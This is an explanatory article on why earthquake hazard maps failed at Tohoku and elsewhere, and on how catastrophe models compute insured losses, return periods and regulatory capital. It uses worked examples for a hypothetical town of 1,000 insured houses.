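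The magnitude-9 Tohoku earthquake of 11 March 2011 exceeded the maximum magnitude that Japan's hazard mappers had assumed for the area. They had forecast a 99% chance of a magnitude-7.5 earthquake off Miyagi, on the Tohoku coast, within 30 years. They had divided the offshore trench, including the part off Fukushima, into segments that they expected to produce earthquakes of magnitude 7 to 8, and assumed that neighbouring segments would not break together. Five segments broke together, releasing about 150 times the energy of the earthquake forecast off Miyagi, and the tsunami went over sea walls 10 metres high.

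More than 19,000 people died or went missing in the 2011 Tohoku earthquake and tsunami. The damage was at least $200 billion, of which insurers paid roughly $35 billion to $40 billion. Stein and colleagues read the 2010 national map as giving the area less than a 0.1% chance in 30 years of shaking at "6-lower" on the Japanese intensity scale, or about once in 30,000 years. The city of Kurihara recorded 7, the top of the scale.

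The low maximum magnitude assumed for Tohoku came from a theory that seemed to fit the data. A 1980 study by Larry Ruff and Hiroo Kanamori found magnitude-9 earthquakes only where ocean floor less than 80 million years old was sliding under a continent faster than 50 mm a year. The ocean floor off Tohoku is older than that, so the theory ruled out a magnitude-9 earthquake there. But such earthquakes happen less than once a decade worldwide, and instruments have measured them reliably only since about 1950, so the pattern was based on a handful of events. The 2004 Sumatra earthquake contradicted the theory by reaching magnitude 9.3 where the predicted maximum was about 8.

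By then, geologists had also found deposits from a large tsunami that struck the Tohoku coast in 869, and some villages had stone tablets telling people not to build below a certain height. Satellite measurements showed strain building up faster than the mappers' assumptions implied. The national map still reflected none of this evidence in 2010. The evidence might have justified a higher maximum magnitude, though Stein and colleagues concede that nobody could have used the satellite data to say how large the earthquake would be or when it would come.

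### Whether one earthquake can refute a map

Robert Geller, a seismologist at the University of Tokyo, argued in 2011 that Japan should discard its hazard map and the methods behind it. Since 1979, every Japanese earthquake that killed ten or more people had struck a place with a relatively low mapped probability, while the mappers concentrated on the Nankai Trough to the south-west. He would have preferred a map showing the same hazard everywhere. Stein and colleagues made the more modest proposal that mapmakers publish the uncertainties and test each map against simple alternatives, including a uniform one.

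They also cited Vladimir Kossobokov and Anastasia Nekrasova's test of the global map that the GSHAP project published in 1999. Large earthquakes after that date often produced much stronger shaking than the map had predicted. Stein and colleagues acknowledged that the test was biased against the map because it considered only places that had a large earthquake.

Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012), in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?*, replied that the critics had confused observations of where earthquakes occur with calculations of ground motion. A map of fatal earthquakes doesn't show how often the shaking at each site exceeded the mapped level. Mark Stirling, who led work on New Zealand's national hazard model, also defended the maps in 2012. The defenders mainly argued that shaking should sometimes exceed the level on a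 475-year map. If 1,000 separate regions each had a correct 475-year map, shaking would exceed the mapped level in about two regions in an average year, and news coverage would focus on those two.

Chance is a good explanation for a single exceedance of the 475-year level. It is a much weaker one for shaking with a mapped return period of 10,000 or 30,000 years, and it cannot explain the failure of the Tohoku forecast, because the model included no magnitude-9 earthquake there.

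The mapmakers' own conduct also counts against the defence that the maps were sound and the earthquakes merely unlikely. Stein, Spencer and Brooks (2015), in *Metrics for Assessing Earthquake-Hazard Map Performance*, note that agencies commonly redraw their maps after a surprise, as Japan did after 2011 and Italy did after an earthquake in 2002. An unlikely earthquake would be no reason to change a map unless it suggested that the map's probabilities were wrong.

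### Counting the sites that exceeded the map

A fair test of a hazard map has to include the sites that had no strong shaking. Steven Ward proposed such a test in 1995, using many sites to make up for a short record. If a map shows shaking with a return period of T years, then after t years the share of sites that have had stronger shaking than the map shows should be about 1 − e^(−t/T). For a 475-year map, that is 10% of sites after 50 years and 65% after 500.

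*Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?* (Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues, 2024) collects comparisons of modeled and historical shaking for five countries, using written accounts of damage to estimate shaking before instruments existed.

| Region | Years of history | Map return period (years) | Sites expected to exceed | Sites that did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
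| California | 162 | 475 | 28.9% | 6.4% |
| Japan | 510 | 475 | 66.0% | 27.0% |
| Nepal | 379 | 475 | 55.0% | 7.3% |
| France | 507 | 475 | 65.6% | 34.0% |
| Italy | 1,008 | 2,500 | 33.5% | 3.3% |

The maps overpredicted shaking everywhere, the opposite of what the three earthquakes suggested. Salditch, Seth Stein and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the way the maps are compared with historical accounts. Maps give ground acceleration and the accounts give intensity, so researchers have to convert one into the other. The standard conversion equations work for average shaking but overstate the intensity of unusually strong shaking, which dominates hazard maps. Correcting for this in California closed 40 to 70% of the gap. The team found no evidence of a systematic fault in the mapping method.

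Some of the gap remains, and the written record is incomplete. *Exploring the Effect of Minimum Magnitude on California Seismic Hazard Models* (Gallahue, Salditch and colleagues, 2023) found that leaving smaller earthquakes, which the Californian accounts often miss, out of the models reduced the discrepancy by 10 to 35%, depending on the magnitude cutoff. It also cites studies elsewhere that found agreement or even underprediction, but those studies considered only the strongest shaking on record. Instrument records avoid the conversion problem. *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations* used about 50 years of records from 143 stations and found that all three models were too high at the shortest return period and compatible with the data at longer ones. The agreement at longer return periods is weak support for the models, because hardly any station had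 recorded shaking that rare.

Even a perfect map can look wrong for decades. Vanneste, Stein and colleagues (2018), in *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations*, generated 10,000 artificial shaking histories and compared them with a map based on the same assumptions. They used a 500-year map, close to the standard 475-year one. In a quiet continental interior, shaking over 50 years exceeded the mapped level at an average of 10% of sites, as it should, but the share in individual histories ranged from almost none to 90%. A map that underestimated the hazard by 93% could go unnoticed for those 50 years. On an active plate boundary, the same test would miss only errors between roughly −20% and +30%. A few decades of data may therefore be enough to test a map in California but not in central Europe.

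A map could pass this test, with the correct share of exceedances nationally, and still be too high in one region and too low in another. The count also doesn't measure how far the shaking went over the mapped level. An insurer with most of its policies in one region needs to know how accurate the map is there and how far the shaking exceeded it.

Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017) continued to argue against the method and added the 1988 earthquake in Spitak, Armenia, to the list of failures.

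### What official practice looks like now

Governments have kept the method and changed the inputs. Japan's later map showed a higher hazard on both its west coast and the coast that the 2011 earthquake struck. Towns facing the Nankai Trough received warnings of tsunamis up to 20 metres high, on the assumption that an earthquake there could be as large as Tohoku's. The sea walls planned for Tohoku were only about 12 metres high, enough for the largest tsunami expected every 200 to 300 years, and land-use planning was meant to reduce the harm from bigger ones. New Zealand raised the hazard factor in its building standard for Christchurch from 0.22 to 0.30 within months of the February earthquake.

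Officials have changed their presentation of the Nankai forecast the most. For years, Japan's Earthquake Research Committee put the chance of a magnitude 8 to 9 earthquake within 30 years at 70 to 80%, and in early 2025 at "about 80%". These figures came from a model in which a larger slip in one earthquake means a longer wait for the next, with slip estimated from how far past earthquakes had lifted a single harbour. In September 2025 the committee allowed for errors in those measurements and widened the range to 60 to 90% or more. It also published a second estimate, of 20 to 50%, from a model that uses only the intervals between earthquakes. The committee said it could not choose between the two on scientific grounds, but advised disaster planners to stress the higher one.

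Spread evenly over 30 years, the two estimates together give annual rates from about 0.7% to 7.7%. An insurer using the lowest rate would charge about a tenth as much to cover the earthquake as one using the highest.

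## Turning an event into an insured loss

Suppose four hurricanes in an event set, A, B, C and D, hit a town where an insurer covers 1,000 houses at $300,000 each. To calculate the insurer's loss from each hurricane, the program looks up the houses (exposure), estimates the share of their value that the wind destroys (vulnerability) and works out who pays (financial terms). On average, A, B, C and D destroy 2%, 10%, 30% and 50% of the houses' value, respectively. Each policy has a $6,000 deductible. A reinsurance contract pays up to $60 million of the insurer's losses above $40 million from any one event.

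### What the insurer knows about each house

Moody's *Unlocking risk differentiation in hurricane modeling* (2026) divides the building characteristics in exposure data into primary ones, which insurers usually have, and secondary ones, which they often lack. The primary characteristics are construction type, building use, year built and number of storeys. The secondary ones include roof age and shape, cladding and the density of nearby trees.

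Insurers have often lacked data on even the primary characteristics. AIR, the modeling firm that Clark founded, found that most companies were missing the building's construction type, its use or both for more than a third of their policies, according to Claims Journal (2005). Light metal buildings are more than three times as vulnerable to hurricane winds as reinforced concrete ones, so a missing construction type can greatly change the modeled loss. By 2010 the rating agency A. M. Best was asking insurers to report on the quality of these data, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Cat Models Only As Good As Given Data* (2010).

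A field can also be filled in incorrectly. AIR found that many commercial policies had the same figure for the replacement value and the coverage limit, which suggests that some companies had copied one into the other. Suppose a policy covers the first $10 million of damage to a building that would cost $20 million to rebuild. Damage of 10% would cost $2 million, but a model given a replacement value of $10 million would estimate $1 million. House values also go out of date. If building costs have risen and the $300,000 houses would now cost $360,000 to rebuild, the model's damage estimate is 17% too low for every hurricane.

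The program also has to turn each address into coordinates, which modelers call geocoding. When it can't find the street address, it may use the centre of the ZIP code or the city instead. AIR Worldwide (2009), as Clark's firm was by then called, gave the example of a highway address in Fairhope, Alabama. During Hurricane Ivan in 2004, bands of 60 mph and 70 mph wind crossed the area, so the wind speed a model used for the building could depend on which of the three points it used.

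Reinsurers often receive only the totals for a postcode, a province or a larger area. The program then spreads the buildings over the area, usually in line with population density, and fills in their characteristics from averages. BRINK's *How To Avoid a Catastrophe Model Failure* warns that different methods of spreading the buildings give different losses, and that modeled losses may be too high or too low if the assumed years of construction differ much from the real ones.

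In *Towards global sensitivity analysis of large-scale flood loss models*, Pianosi, Sarailidis and colleagues (2026) measured how less detailed data affects loss estimates for more than 300,000 insured assets in Queensland, Australia. They used a commercial flood model from JBA Risk Management, where several of them work. They made three coarser versions of a portfolio with exact coordinates, and these generally produced higher average annual losses. Spreading the buildings out exposed more of them to any given flood, and filling in averages for their characteristics made them look more vulnerable. The share of residential buildings, which the model treats as more easily damaged than commercial ones, rose from 77% in the detailed portfolio to between 94% and 100% in the coarser ones. The share of buildings with a floor less than 40 cm above the ground rose from 32% to 100% in the coarsest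 version.

If an insurer's houses all stand on one beach, the program could treat many of them as inland and understate the loss from the worst storm.

### From wind speed to damage

A vulnerability function expresses damage as a damage ratio, the cost of repair divided by the replacement value, so

loss = replacement value × damage ratio.

Modelers can estimate the function from claims by fitting a curve to the damage and wind speed at each house. Claims show what repairs cost, but there are few for the strongest winds. Customers also don't file claims for damage below their deductible, so an average of filed claims overstates the damage to a typical house unless the modeler includes houses without claims.

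The alternative is to simulate a house part by part. Engineers give each roof panel, window and door a random strength based on laboratory tests, raise the wind speed in steps and record which parts fail. Thousands of runs give them a range of damage for every wind speed, including speeds the town has never experienced. They then convert the damage into money. ARA (2026), the engineering firm behind the HurLoss hurricane model, does this using national repair prices and thousands of closed claims, which help it estimate damage inside the building.

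Most models combine several kinds of evidence. *A Model to Predict Hurricanes Induced Losses* (Pinelli, Subramanian and colleagues, 2003) used surveys of Florida's housing, laboratory studies, post-storm inspections, claims and engineering judgment. Modelers can use one source to correct another. AIR Worldwide's *With Wind Vulnerability, Bigger Is Better...Up to a Point* (2015) found that, in claims for expensive homes, the damage ratio fell as floor area rose. It suggested several explanations, including better maintenance and differences in shape, which are hard to separate using claims alone. ARA reports that the effect of a building's size and complexity changes with wind speed, so a fixed discount for large houses would be wrong.

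Detail in the input does not always affect the damage estimate. According to slides from a meeting of CAGNY (2020), an association of actuaries in New York, masonry buildings come in three types: unreinforced, partially reinforced and reinforced. Models typically offer two types, and insurers typically record one. Also according to the slides, some models offer more options for describing a building than they have damage curves, so a user can choose a more specific description without changing the result.

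Published curves also differ from each other. For floods on the Rhine, Pianosi and colleagues separately averaged the lowest and highest damage ratios reported in eight earlier studies. For water 1 to 1.7 metres deep, the averages were 1% and 30%. Above 3 metres, they were 22% and 68%.

Even a correct curve gives only the average damage for a type of building. Two houses built to the same plan can suffer very different damage in the same wind because one has a badly nailed roof or a tree falls on it. Most models therefore use a probability distribution of damage at each wind speed. *QuPARA* (2013), which describes a system for analysing portfolios of reinsurance contracts, calls this uncertainty about damage secondary, to distinguish it from the primary uncertainty about whether the event happens. The flood model in *Fast return-level estimates for flood insurance via an improved Bennett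 inequality* (2023) gives each building some chance of no damage. If there is damage, the damage ratio follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1.

### Who pays

The ground-up loss is the total cost of the damage. Subtracting the part customers bear under their policies gives the gross loss, and subtracting what reinsurers pay gives the insurer's net loss. The order of the calculations affects the result. Oasis LMF's *Financial Module*, the documentation of an open-source platform for catastrophe models, describes a program that applies the terms for each kind of cover, such as the building or its contents, then those for the site, and then those for the whole policy. At each level, the program subtracts deductibles before applying limits, and it applies reinsurance last.

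If every house suffers exactly the average damage, the four hurricanes cost:

| Hurricane | Mean damage | Ground-up loss | After deductibles | Reinsurers pay | Insurer's net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | $6m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10% | $30m | $24m | 0 | $24m |
| C | 30% | $90m | $84m | $44m | $40m |
| D | 50% | $150m | $144m | $60m | $84m |

In hurricane C, the insurer owes $84 million after deductibles. It bears the first $40 million and the reinsurers pay the other $44 million. Hurricane D uses up all $60 million of reinsurance, and the insurer pays the rest. Ground-up losses are two-thirds higher in D than in C, but the insurer's net loss more than doubles.

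The deductible in the example is 2% of the house's value. According to the Florida Department of Financial Services' *Florida's Hurricane Deductible*, hurricane deductibles in the state are typically 2%, 5% or 10% of the cover on the dwelling. With a 10% deductible, the insurer's loss from hurricane B would be zero. Florida customers who stay with one insurer pay only one hurricane deductible per calendar year, so a second storm like B in the same year could cost the insurer up to $30 million instead of $24 million. A program that applies the full deductible to every storm would underestimate that second loss.

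Calculating the insured loss for even one house can take several steps. In an example from Oasis LMF, a storm does $100,000 of damage to a house, $10,000 to other structures on the property and $25,000 to the contents, and the family spends $400 on temporary accommodation. The policy has a $1,000 deductible on the combined property losses and a separate $2,000 deductible on accommodation. The insurer owes $134,000 for the property and nothing for the accommodation. Adding up all four losses before subtracting both deductibles would incorrectly give $132,400.

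The order of the reinsurance contracts can matter much more. Suppose the insurer also had a quota share, a contract under which reinsurers take a fixed share of every loss, in this case half. If the quota share applies first, it reduces the $84 million loss from hurricane C to $42 million. The catastrophe contract then pays $2 million, leaving the insurer with a $40 million loss. If the catastrophe contract applies first, it pays $44 million, and the quota share halves the remaining $40 million to $20 million. The modeler therefore has to enter both the contracts' terms and the order in which they apply.

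### Why hurricane A costs more than zero

The table shows no insured loss for hurricane A because the average damage, $6,000 per house, equals the deductible. But the damage will not be the same at every house. Here are four ways in which the same $6 million of damage could fall:

| Damage | Undamaged houses | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Every house loses $6,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 houses lose $12,000 each | 500 | $3.0m |
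| 200 houses lose $30,000 each | 800 | $4.8m |
| 20 houses are total losses | 980 | $5.88m |

A house with no damage does nothing to reduce the claim from a house with $30,000 of damage, because a customer's unused deductible does not pass to a neighbour. In general, for a loss X and a deductible d,

E[max(X − d, 0)] ≥ max(E[X] − d, 0),

where E is the average. The right-hand side is what a program calculates when it applies the deductible to the average loss, and it can never be too high.

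The error is much smaller for stronger hurricanes. If a fifth of the houses had no damage in hurricane B and the others had $37,500 each, deductibles would remove $4.8 million instead of $6 million, and the insurer would pay $25.2 million instead of $24 million. In hurricane D, nearly every house would have more than $6,000 of damage, so the spread would hardly matter. But mild hurricanes usually come more often than severe ones, so leaving out their claims could noticeably lower the estimated average annual loss.

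The spread of the total loss depends on whether the houses' losses tend to be high or low together. Suppose the damage to a house in hurricane B averages $30,000 with a standard deviation of $45,000. If the houses' losses are independent, the standard deviation of the total is $45,000 × √1,000, or $1.4 million, less than 5% of the $30 million average. If the correlation between each pair of houses is only 0.1, the standard deviation of the total is $14.3 million. The insured loss would then have a real chance of passing $40 million, and the reinsurers might have to pay even though the average loss is too small to require it.

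Losses at nearby properties may be correlated, for example because the same builder put up a whole street or because the model underestimated the wind over half the town. The flood model in *Fast return-level estimates for flood insurance via an improved Bennett inequality* treats individual losses as independent once it has accounted for water depth and vulnerability. Verisk's *Touchstone Financial Module* (2024) instead includes a correlation between nearby locations, which the company checked against claims from US hurricanes.

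### Which inputs matter most

Because the loss is value times damage ratio, a 20% error in either one has the same effect, as long as no house reaches its policy limit. The effect on the insurer's net loss depends on where the event falls in the reinsurance:

| Hurricane | Net loss | Net loss if values or damage ratios are 20% higher |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | $1.2m |
| B | $24m | $30m |
| C | $40m | $42m |
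| D | $84m | $114m |

Reinsurers bear nearly all of the extra loss in hurricane C. In hurricane D they have already paid up to their contract's limit, so a 20% error in damage becomes a 36% error in the insurer's net loss.

Pianosi and colleagues varied a flood model's inputs all at once to find out which are uncertain enough to matter. Changing one input at a time is more common but misses interactions between them. For the Rhine basin, they ran the JBA model with 400 combinations of building values, damage ratios, flood frequencies and return periods for the flood maps. The damage ratio was the largest source of uncertainty in average annual loss almost everywhere. Flood frequency was the largest source in as many areas as the damage ratio only after they halved the damage ratio's range. In Queensland, the damage ratio again mattered most, followed by the precision of the building locations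 in the portfolio. The choice of climate scenario mattered least, though all the scenarios came from a single climate model.

These rankings depend on the ranges the researchers chose. They used plus or minus 50% for flood frequency, which they acknowledged was arbitrary in most of the basin, and they left out errors in the data on flood defences. Average annual loss reflects frequent, moderate floods, so an error in the hazard part may matter far more for a peril in which a single rare event dominates the losses. This happened off Tohoku, where the hazard model had no magnitude-9 earthquake.

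Building features can matter as much as the choice of curve. AIR Worldwide (2007) ran a portfolio of commercial buildings through its model with the best and worst version of each feature. Roof anchoring changed the loss by 22%, roof shape by 21% and window shutters by 19%. Losses were 50% below the base figure with every feature at its best and 65% above it with every feature at its worst. If those percentages applied to hurricane C, the ground-up loss could be anywhere from $45 million to $148.5 million. The insurer's net loss could be anywhere from $39 million, with reinsurers paying nothing, to $82.5 million.

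Born, Dumm and Johnson (2023) found similar interactions for earthquakes. They modeled the 34 buildings that stood on the university campus at Northridge, California, during the 1994 earthquake, varying the event catalog and the buildings' locations, heights and construction types. Accuracy was critical for some inputs, including whether the construction was steel, and the effect of one input could depend on another.

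Users' assumptions about missing data can change the price of reinsurance even when the model and the portfolio stay the same. *Catastrophe Model Implementation Uncertainty* (2015) describes a test in which the reinsurer TransRe ran one portfolio of Chinese property through a typhoon model, using the construction types and building heights assumed by each of ten large Chinese insurers. The highest losses were more than double the lowest. TransRe thought it unlikely that the insurers' actual buildings differed that much, since all ten had large national portfolios. The calculated price of one layer of reinsurance ranged from 5% to 14% of the maximum payout, or $3 million to $8.4 million a year on a $60 million contract like the one in the example.

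Better data may change the loss estimates for most individual houses while barely changing the total. Moody's, which now owns RMS, ran its hurricane model on more than a million US homes, first with only the primary characteristics and then with details such as roof age and cladding extracted from aerial images. The average annual loss for the whole portfolio rose by 6%, but the estimate changed by more than 15% for nearly two-thirds of the homes, with 374,480 going up and 244,214 going down. The modeled loss for a single-storey house in Fort Myers, Florida, built in 1988, fell by 53% when the inputs included its new roof and the roof's favourable shape.

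Moody's sells the image data, and the study compares two runs of its own model without checking either against claims. It therefore shows how much roof data changes the model's estimates, but not whether it makes them more accurate. If it does, an insurer that prices all these homes by their primary characteristics will tend to lose the safer ones to competitors who know about the roofs, and keep the riskier ones at an average price that is too low for them.

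## Reading the output: return periods and capital requirements

To set a price and decide how much capital to hold (assets beyond what it owes), the insurer needs to know how often each of the four hurricanes comes as well as the loss it causes. Suppose A, B, C and D hit the town at annual rates of 0.10, 0.03, 0.008 and 0.002. Unless stated otherwise, the losses below are what the insurer owes after deductibles and before reinsurance, with hurricane A's loss counted as zero.

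### From event losses to a curve

The modeler ranks the hurricanes by loss and adds up the rates, starting from the most expensive:

| Hurricane | Insured loss | Annual rate | Rate of losses at least this large | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | $144m | 0.002 | 0.002 | 500 years |
| C | $84m | 0.008 | 0.010 | 100 years |
| B | $24m | 0.030 | 0.040 | 25 years |

Plotting the losses against their annual chances gives the exceedance probability curve. The curve has steps here because there are only three loss sizes, and a real event set gives a much smoother one.

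An annual rate differs from the probability of at least one storm in a year, because one year can bring two storms. The Poisson formula turns a rate of 0.04 into a probability of 3.9%, so the correction hardly matters here. It matters more for events that happen once a year on average, which have only a 63% chance of happening at least once in a given year. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021) makes the same kind of correction for five hurricane categories, whose annual probabilities add up to 9%, while the chance of at least one hurricane is 8.73%.

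To find the average annual loss, the modeler multiplies each loss by its rate and adds the results:

0.03 × $24m + 0.008 × $84m + 0.002 × $144m = $1.68m

That is $1,680 per house, although the insurer pays nothing in about 96 years out of 100.

*Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* (Homer and Li, 2017) describes the two main formats in which vendors supply results. RMS's format was a list of events, each with a rate, an average loss and a measure of how much the loss could vary. AIR's was a list of simulated years and the losses in each, much like a claims history. If there are 10,000 simulated years, the user sorts them by loss. The 100th largest is the 100-year loss, and the 50th largest is the 200-year loss.

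The American Academy of Actuaries' *Uses of Catastrophe Model Output* calculates a price by adding a charge for expenses and a risk load to the average annual loss. The risk load pays for the capital that the insurer must keep available for bad years. In the paper's example for Florida homes, the risk load is twice the average annual loss for hurricane wind, but only half the average annual loss for tornadoes and straight-line winds. The hurricane wind premium for a home with $207,500 of building cover is $2,254 a year, about a quarter of which covers the average loss.

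The Academy bases its risk load on the standard deviation of losses. For the one-town portfolio, the standard deviation of yearly losses is about $10.7 million, more than six times the average. Adding all of that and the Academy's 27% for expenses would bring the premium to about $17,000 per house. Few homeowners would pay that, so an insurer with all its houses in one town has to buy reinsurance or find customers elsewhere.

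### The largest loss or the whole year's

In Homer and Li's four-year example, the only year with more than one event has losses of 500 and 300. Modelers can record that year as 500, its largest loss, or as 800, its total. Each year's largest loss is used to build the occurrence exceedance probability (OEP) curve, and each year's total is used to build the aggregate exceedance probability (AEP) curve.

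The two curves nearly coincide for the 1,000 houses, because two loss-making hurricanes would strike in the same year only about once in 1,300 years. They can be far apart for thunderstorms. According to Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026), severe thunderstorms in 2025 cost insurers an average of $771 million each, and thunderstorms make up 40% of Verisk's modeled global average annual loss, or about $68 billion. It would take nearly 90 storms of that average size to reach that total, so the loss from the year's largest storm is a poor estimate of the loss for the whole year.

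Insurers usually buy reinsurance per event, according to the documentation of Aggregate, an actuarial program, so they look at the largest-loss curve when buying it. Capital has to last the whole year, so the annual total is usually the better guide to how much to hold. If hurricane B struck the town twice in one year, the insurer would lose at least $48 million. Its reinsurance contract, which covers losses above $40 million from a single event, would pay nothing because neither storm's loss would exceed that amount.

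### Two measures of the tail

Value at risk is the loss at a chosen percentile. At 99.5%, it is the 1-in-200-year loss, which has a 0.5% chance of being reached or exceeded in a given year. In the example, there is a 1% chance of losing at least $84 million and a 0.2% chance of losing $144 million, so the 1-in-200-year loss is $84 million. This figure and those below leave out the small chance of two hurricanes in one year.

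Tail value at risk is the average loss in the years beyond the percentile. For a percentile q,

TVaR(q) = 1/(1 − q) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from q to 1.

Hurricane D accounts for 0.2 percentage points of the worst 0.5% of years, and hurricane C accounts for the other 0.3. The average loss in those years is (0.2 × $144m + 0.3 × $84m) / 0.5, or $108 million.

Value at risk depends on how often losses exceed the threshold, but not on how large those losses are. If hurricane D cost $500 million instead of $144 million, the 1-in-200 loss would still be $84 million, but the average of the worst 0.5% of years would rise to about $250 million.

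Value at risk can also jump after a small change in a rate. If D's rate were 0.006 instead of 0.002, D alone would have more than a 0.5% chance of occurring each year, and the 1-in-200 loss would rise from $84 million to $144 million. The jump happens as the rate passes 0.005, by which point tail value at risk has risen gradually to nearly $144 million.

The insurer is unlikely to know which rate is right, because of the short-record problem described for the event set. The probability of a 150-year record with no storm like D is 74% at the lower rate and 41% at the higher one, so such a record favours the lower rate by less than two to one. The choice of rate changes the 1-in-200 loss by $60 million.

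Value at risk can also penalise an insurer for spreading its risk. Suppose an insurer covers two distant towns, each with an independent 0.4% chance a year of a $100 million loss. The 1-in-200 loss for either town alone is zero, because 0.4% is below 0.5%. For both together, the chance of a loss is about 0.8%, so the 1-in-200 loss is $100 million. Two insurers covering one town each would seem to need no capital for these losses. Tail value at risk doesn't have this fault, because it is $80 million for each town alone and about $100 million for both together, less than the $160 million sum.

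AIR Worldwide (2011) preferred a third measure, "window" value at risk, which averages only the losses between two percentiles, such as those in years between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The firm argued that nobody can afford to protect against the most extreme losses, and that this measure generally changes less when the model changes. It would not help the 1,000-house insurer much, because dropping the extreme tail makes a measure steadier only if the doubtful events are in the part it drops. Tripling D's rate raises the average loss in that window from $91 million to $117 million, slightly more in percentage terms than the rise in the average of the worst 1% of years.

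### What regulators and rating agencies require

Solvency II, the European Union's insurance law, sets the capital requirement at the 99.5% value at risk over one year. The relevant article, reproduced in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, applies this to the insurer's own funds, roughly its assets minus its liabilities. The requirement covers all quantifiable risks, including investment losses and ordinary claims, as well as the business the insurer expects to write over the next 12 months. A catastrophe model therefore supplies only one input, and the insurer also has to estimate how often a catastrophe would coincide with other losses.

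Insurers can calculate the requirement using a standard formula or, with their supervisor's approval, an internal model. Under Article 122 of *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), an internal model may use a different time period or risk measure as long as the result gives policyholders equivalent protection.

The Swiss Solvency Test uses tail value at risk at 99% over one year, which is the average loss in the worst 1% of years. A Swiss insurer therefore needs credible estimates of both how often extreme years occur and how large their losses are. The event set has to include the largest plausible events, such as the magnitude-9 earthquake off Tohoku that the Japanese model left out.

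Lloyd's is a London insurance market made up of separately funded syndicates. Its guidance for 2027 requires each syndicate to report several catastrophe figures. The business forecast includes the 1-in-30 annual total and estimated losses from set disaster scenarios. The capital return includes the average and 1-in-200 losses, both over one year and to "ultimate", meaning until the syndicate has settled every claim. The ultimate figure matters because early estimates can be badly wrong, as they were after Hurricane Andrew. If a storm hits late in the year, the final loss could be twice the year-end estimate.

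State regulators in the United States use a risk-based capital formula maintained by their association, the NAIC. The instructions in the NAIC's *RBC Proposal Form* (2026) require insurers to report their losses in the worst year in 50, 100, 250 and 500 for each peril, but the capital charge uses only the worst year in 100. Insurers should preferably report annual totals, but may report the largest single event if they manage their risk that way. They can use one or a combination of approved vendor models. To use its own model, an insurer needs written permission, a validation report and a comparison with at least one approved model.

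The US charge is the insurer's loss after reinsurance plus 1.8% of most of the money it would recover from reinsurers, in case some of them fail to pay. In the town, hurricane C is the 1-in-100 loss. It costs the insurer $40 million after reinsurers pay $44 million, so the hurricane charge is $40.8 million. Tripling D's rate would not change the charge, because at 0.6% a year D would still be rarer than 1 in 100, even though it would cost the insurer $84 million after reinsurance, more than twice the charge. But lowering C's rate only slightly, from 0.8% to 0.7% a year, would reduce the 1-in-100 loss to hurricane B's $24 million.

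The NAIC combines the charges for different perils by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. With a $30 million earthquake charge as well, the insurer's total would be $50.6 million instead of $70.8 million. The total is lower than the sum because the worst hurricane and the worst earthquake are unlikely to come in the same year. The square root rule is exact for the standard deviations of independent losses, but only an approximation for percentiles. For example, if two independent perils each had a 0.8% chance of a $100 million loss, the 1-in-100-year loss for each would be zero, so the rule would give a total of zero, although the chance of at least one such loss would be about 1.6%.

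The charge originally covered only hurricanes and earthquakes. According to the NAIC's *Property and Casualty Risk-Based Capital Newsletter* (2026), regulators voted in March 2026 to add wildfire, partly because the outputs of wildfire models had become more consistent since a 2022 review. Consistency is a weak reason for confidence in the models, because models built from the same fire records can share the same errors. In July 2026 the NAIC asked for comments on a proposal to add severe thunderstorms in 2027.

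The rating agency A. M. Best has no legal power over insurers, but a poor rating can drive away their customers. Homer and Li reported in 2017 that A. M. Best asked companies for their 100-year wind loss and 250-year earthquake loss, both based on the largest event in a year. The agency now calculates its capital ratio at several confidence levels, the strictest of which is 99.6%, or 1 in 250 years.

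The table applies the main measures to the 1,000 houses alone, before reinsurance. The insurer's full capital requirement would also depend on its other business.

| Standard | Measure | D's rate 0.002 | D's rate 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US risk-based capital | 1-in-100 loss | $84m | $84m |
| Swiss Solvency Test | Average of worst 1% of years | $96m | $120m |
| Solvency II and Lloyd's | 1-in-200 loss | $84m | $144m |
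| A. M. Best, strictest level | 1-in-250 loss | $84m | $144m |

At the lower rate, three of the four standards give the same figure. An insurer that checked only those three would not see how close it was to needing another $60 million.

### How people misread return periods

A 100-year loss has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year, though people often take it to be one that comes once a century. The chance of at least one is 26% over 30 years and 63% over 100. If hurricane C strikes this year, the model gives the same chance of another next year. Some earthquake models, such as the Japanese forecasts for the Nankai Trough, make the chance depend on the time since the last earthquake, but most hurricane models have no such dependence.

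The industry calls the loss at a return period the "probable maximum loss", which encourages another mistake, reading it as the largest loss that could occur. The 100-year loss is the smallest loss in the worst 1% of years. In the town it is $84 million, but the average loss in those years is $96 million, and hurricane D costs $144 million. Homer and Li note that people also use the term loosely for any large loss, without giving a probability.

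In September 2026, Verisk put the world's average annual insured loss from natural catastrophes at $171 billion, the 100-year loss at $477 billion and the 250-year loss at $606 billion. The last two figures are totals for a whole year, so a $477 billion year could consist of one enormous hurricane and hundreds of smaller disasters. The global 100-year loss is less than three times the average, compared with 50 times for the town, because bad years in one part of the world often coincide with ordinary years elsewhere.

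Losses at the same return period can't simply be added together. Verisk gives a 100-year loss for each of five regions:

| Region | Average annual loss | 100-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| North America | $124bn | $433bn |
| Europe | $24bn | $101bn |
| Latin America | $7bn | $67bn |
| Asia | $10bn | $58bn |
| Oceania | $5bn | $35bn |
| Sum of the regions | $170bn | $694bn |
| Verisk's global figure | $171bn | $477bn |

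The regional averages add up to the global average, apart from rounding, but the regional 100-year losses add up to 45% more than the global 100-year loss, because the five regions would rarely all have their worst year in a century at once. To combine portfolios correctly, a modeler adds their losses within each simulated year and then sorts the totals. Homer and Li warn that the simulated years must match across portfolios. If two insurers on the same coast merge and the modeler draws a random year for each separately, one hurricane hitting both is treated as two unrelated storms, and the combined loss comes out too small.

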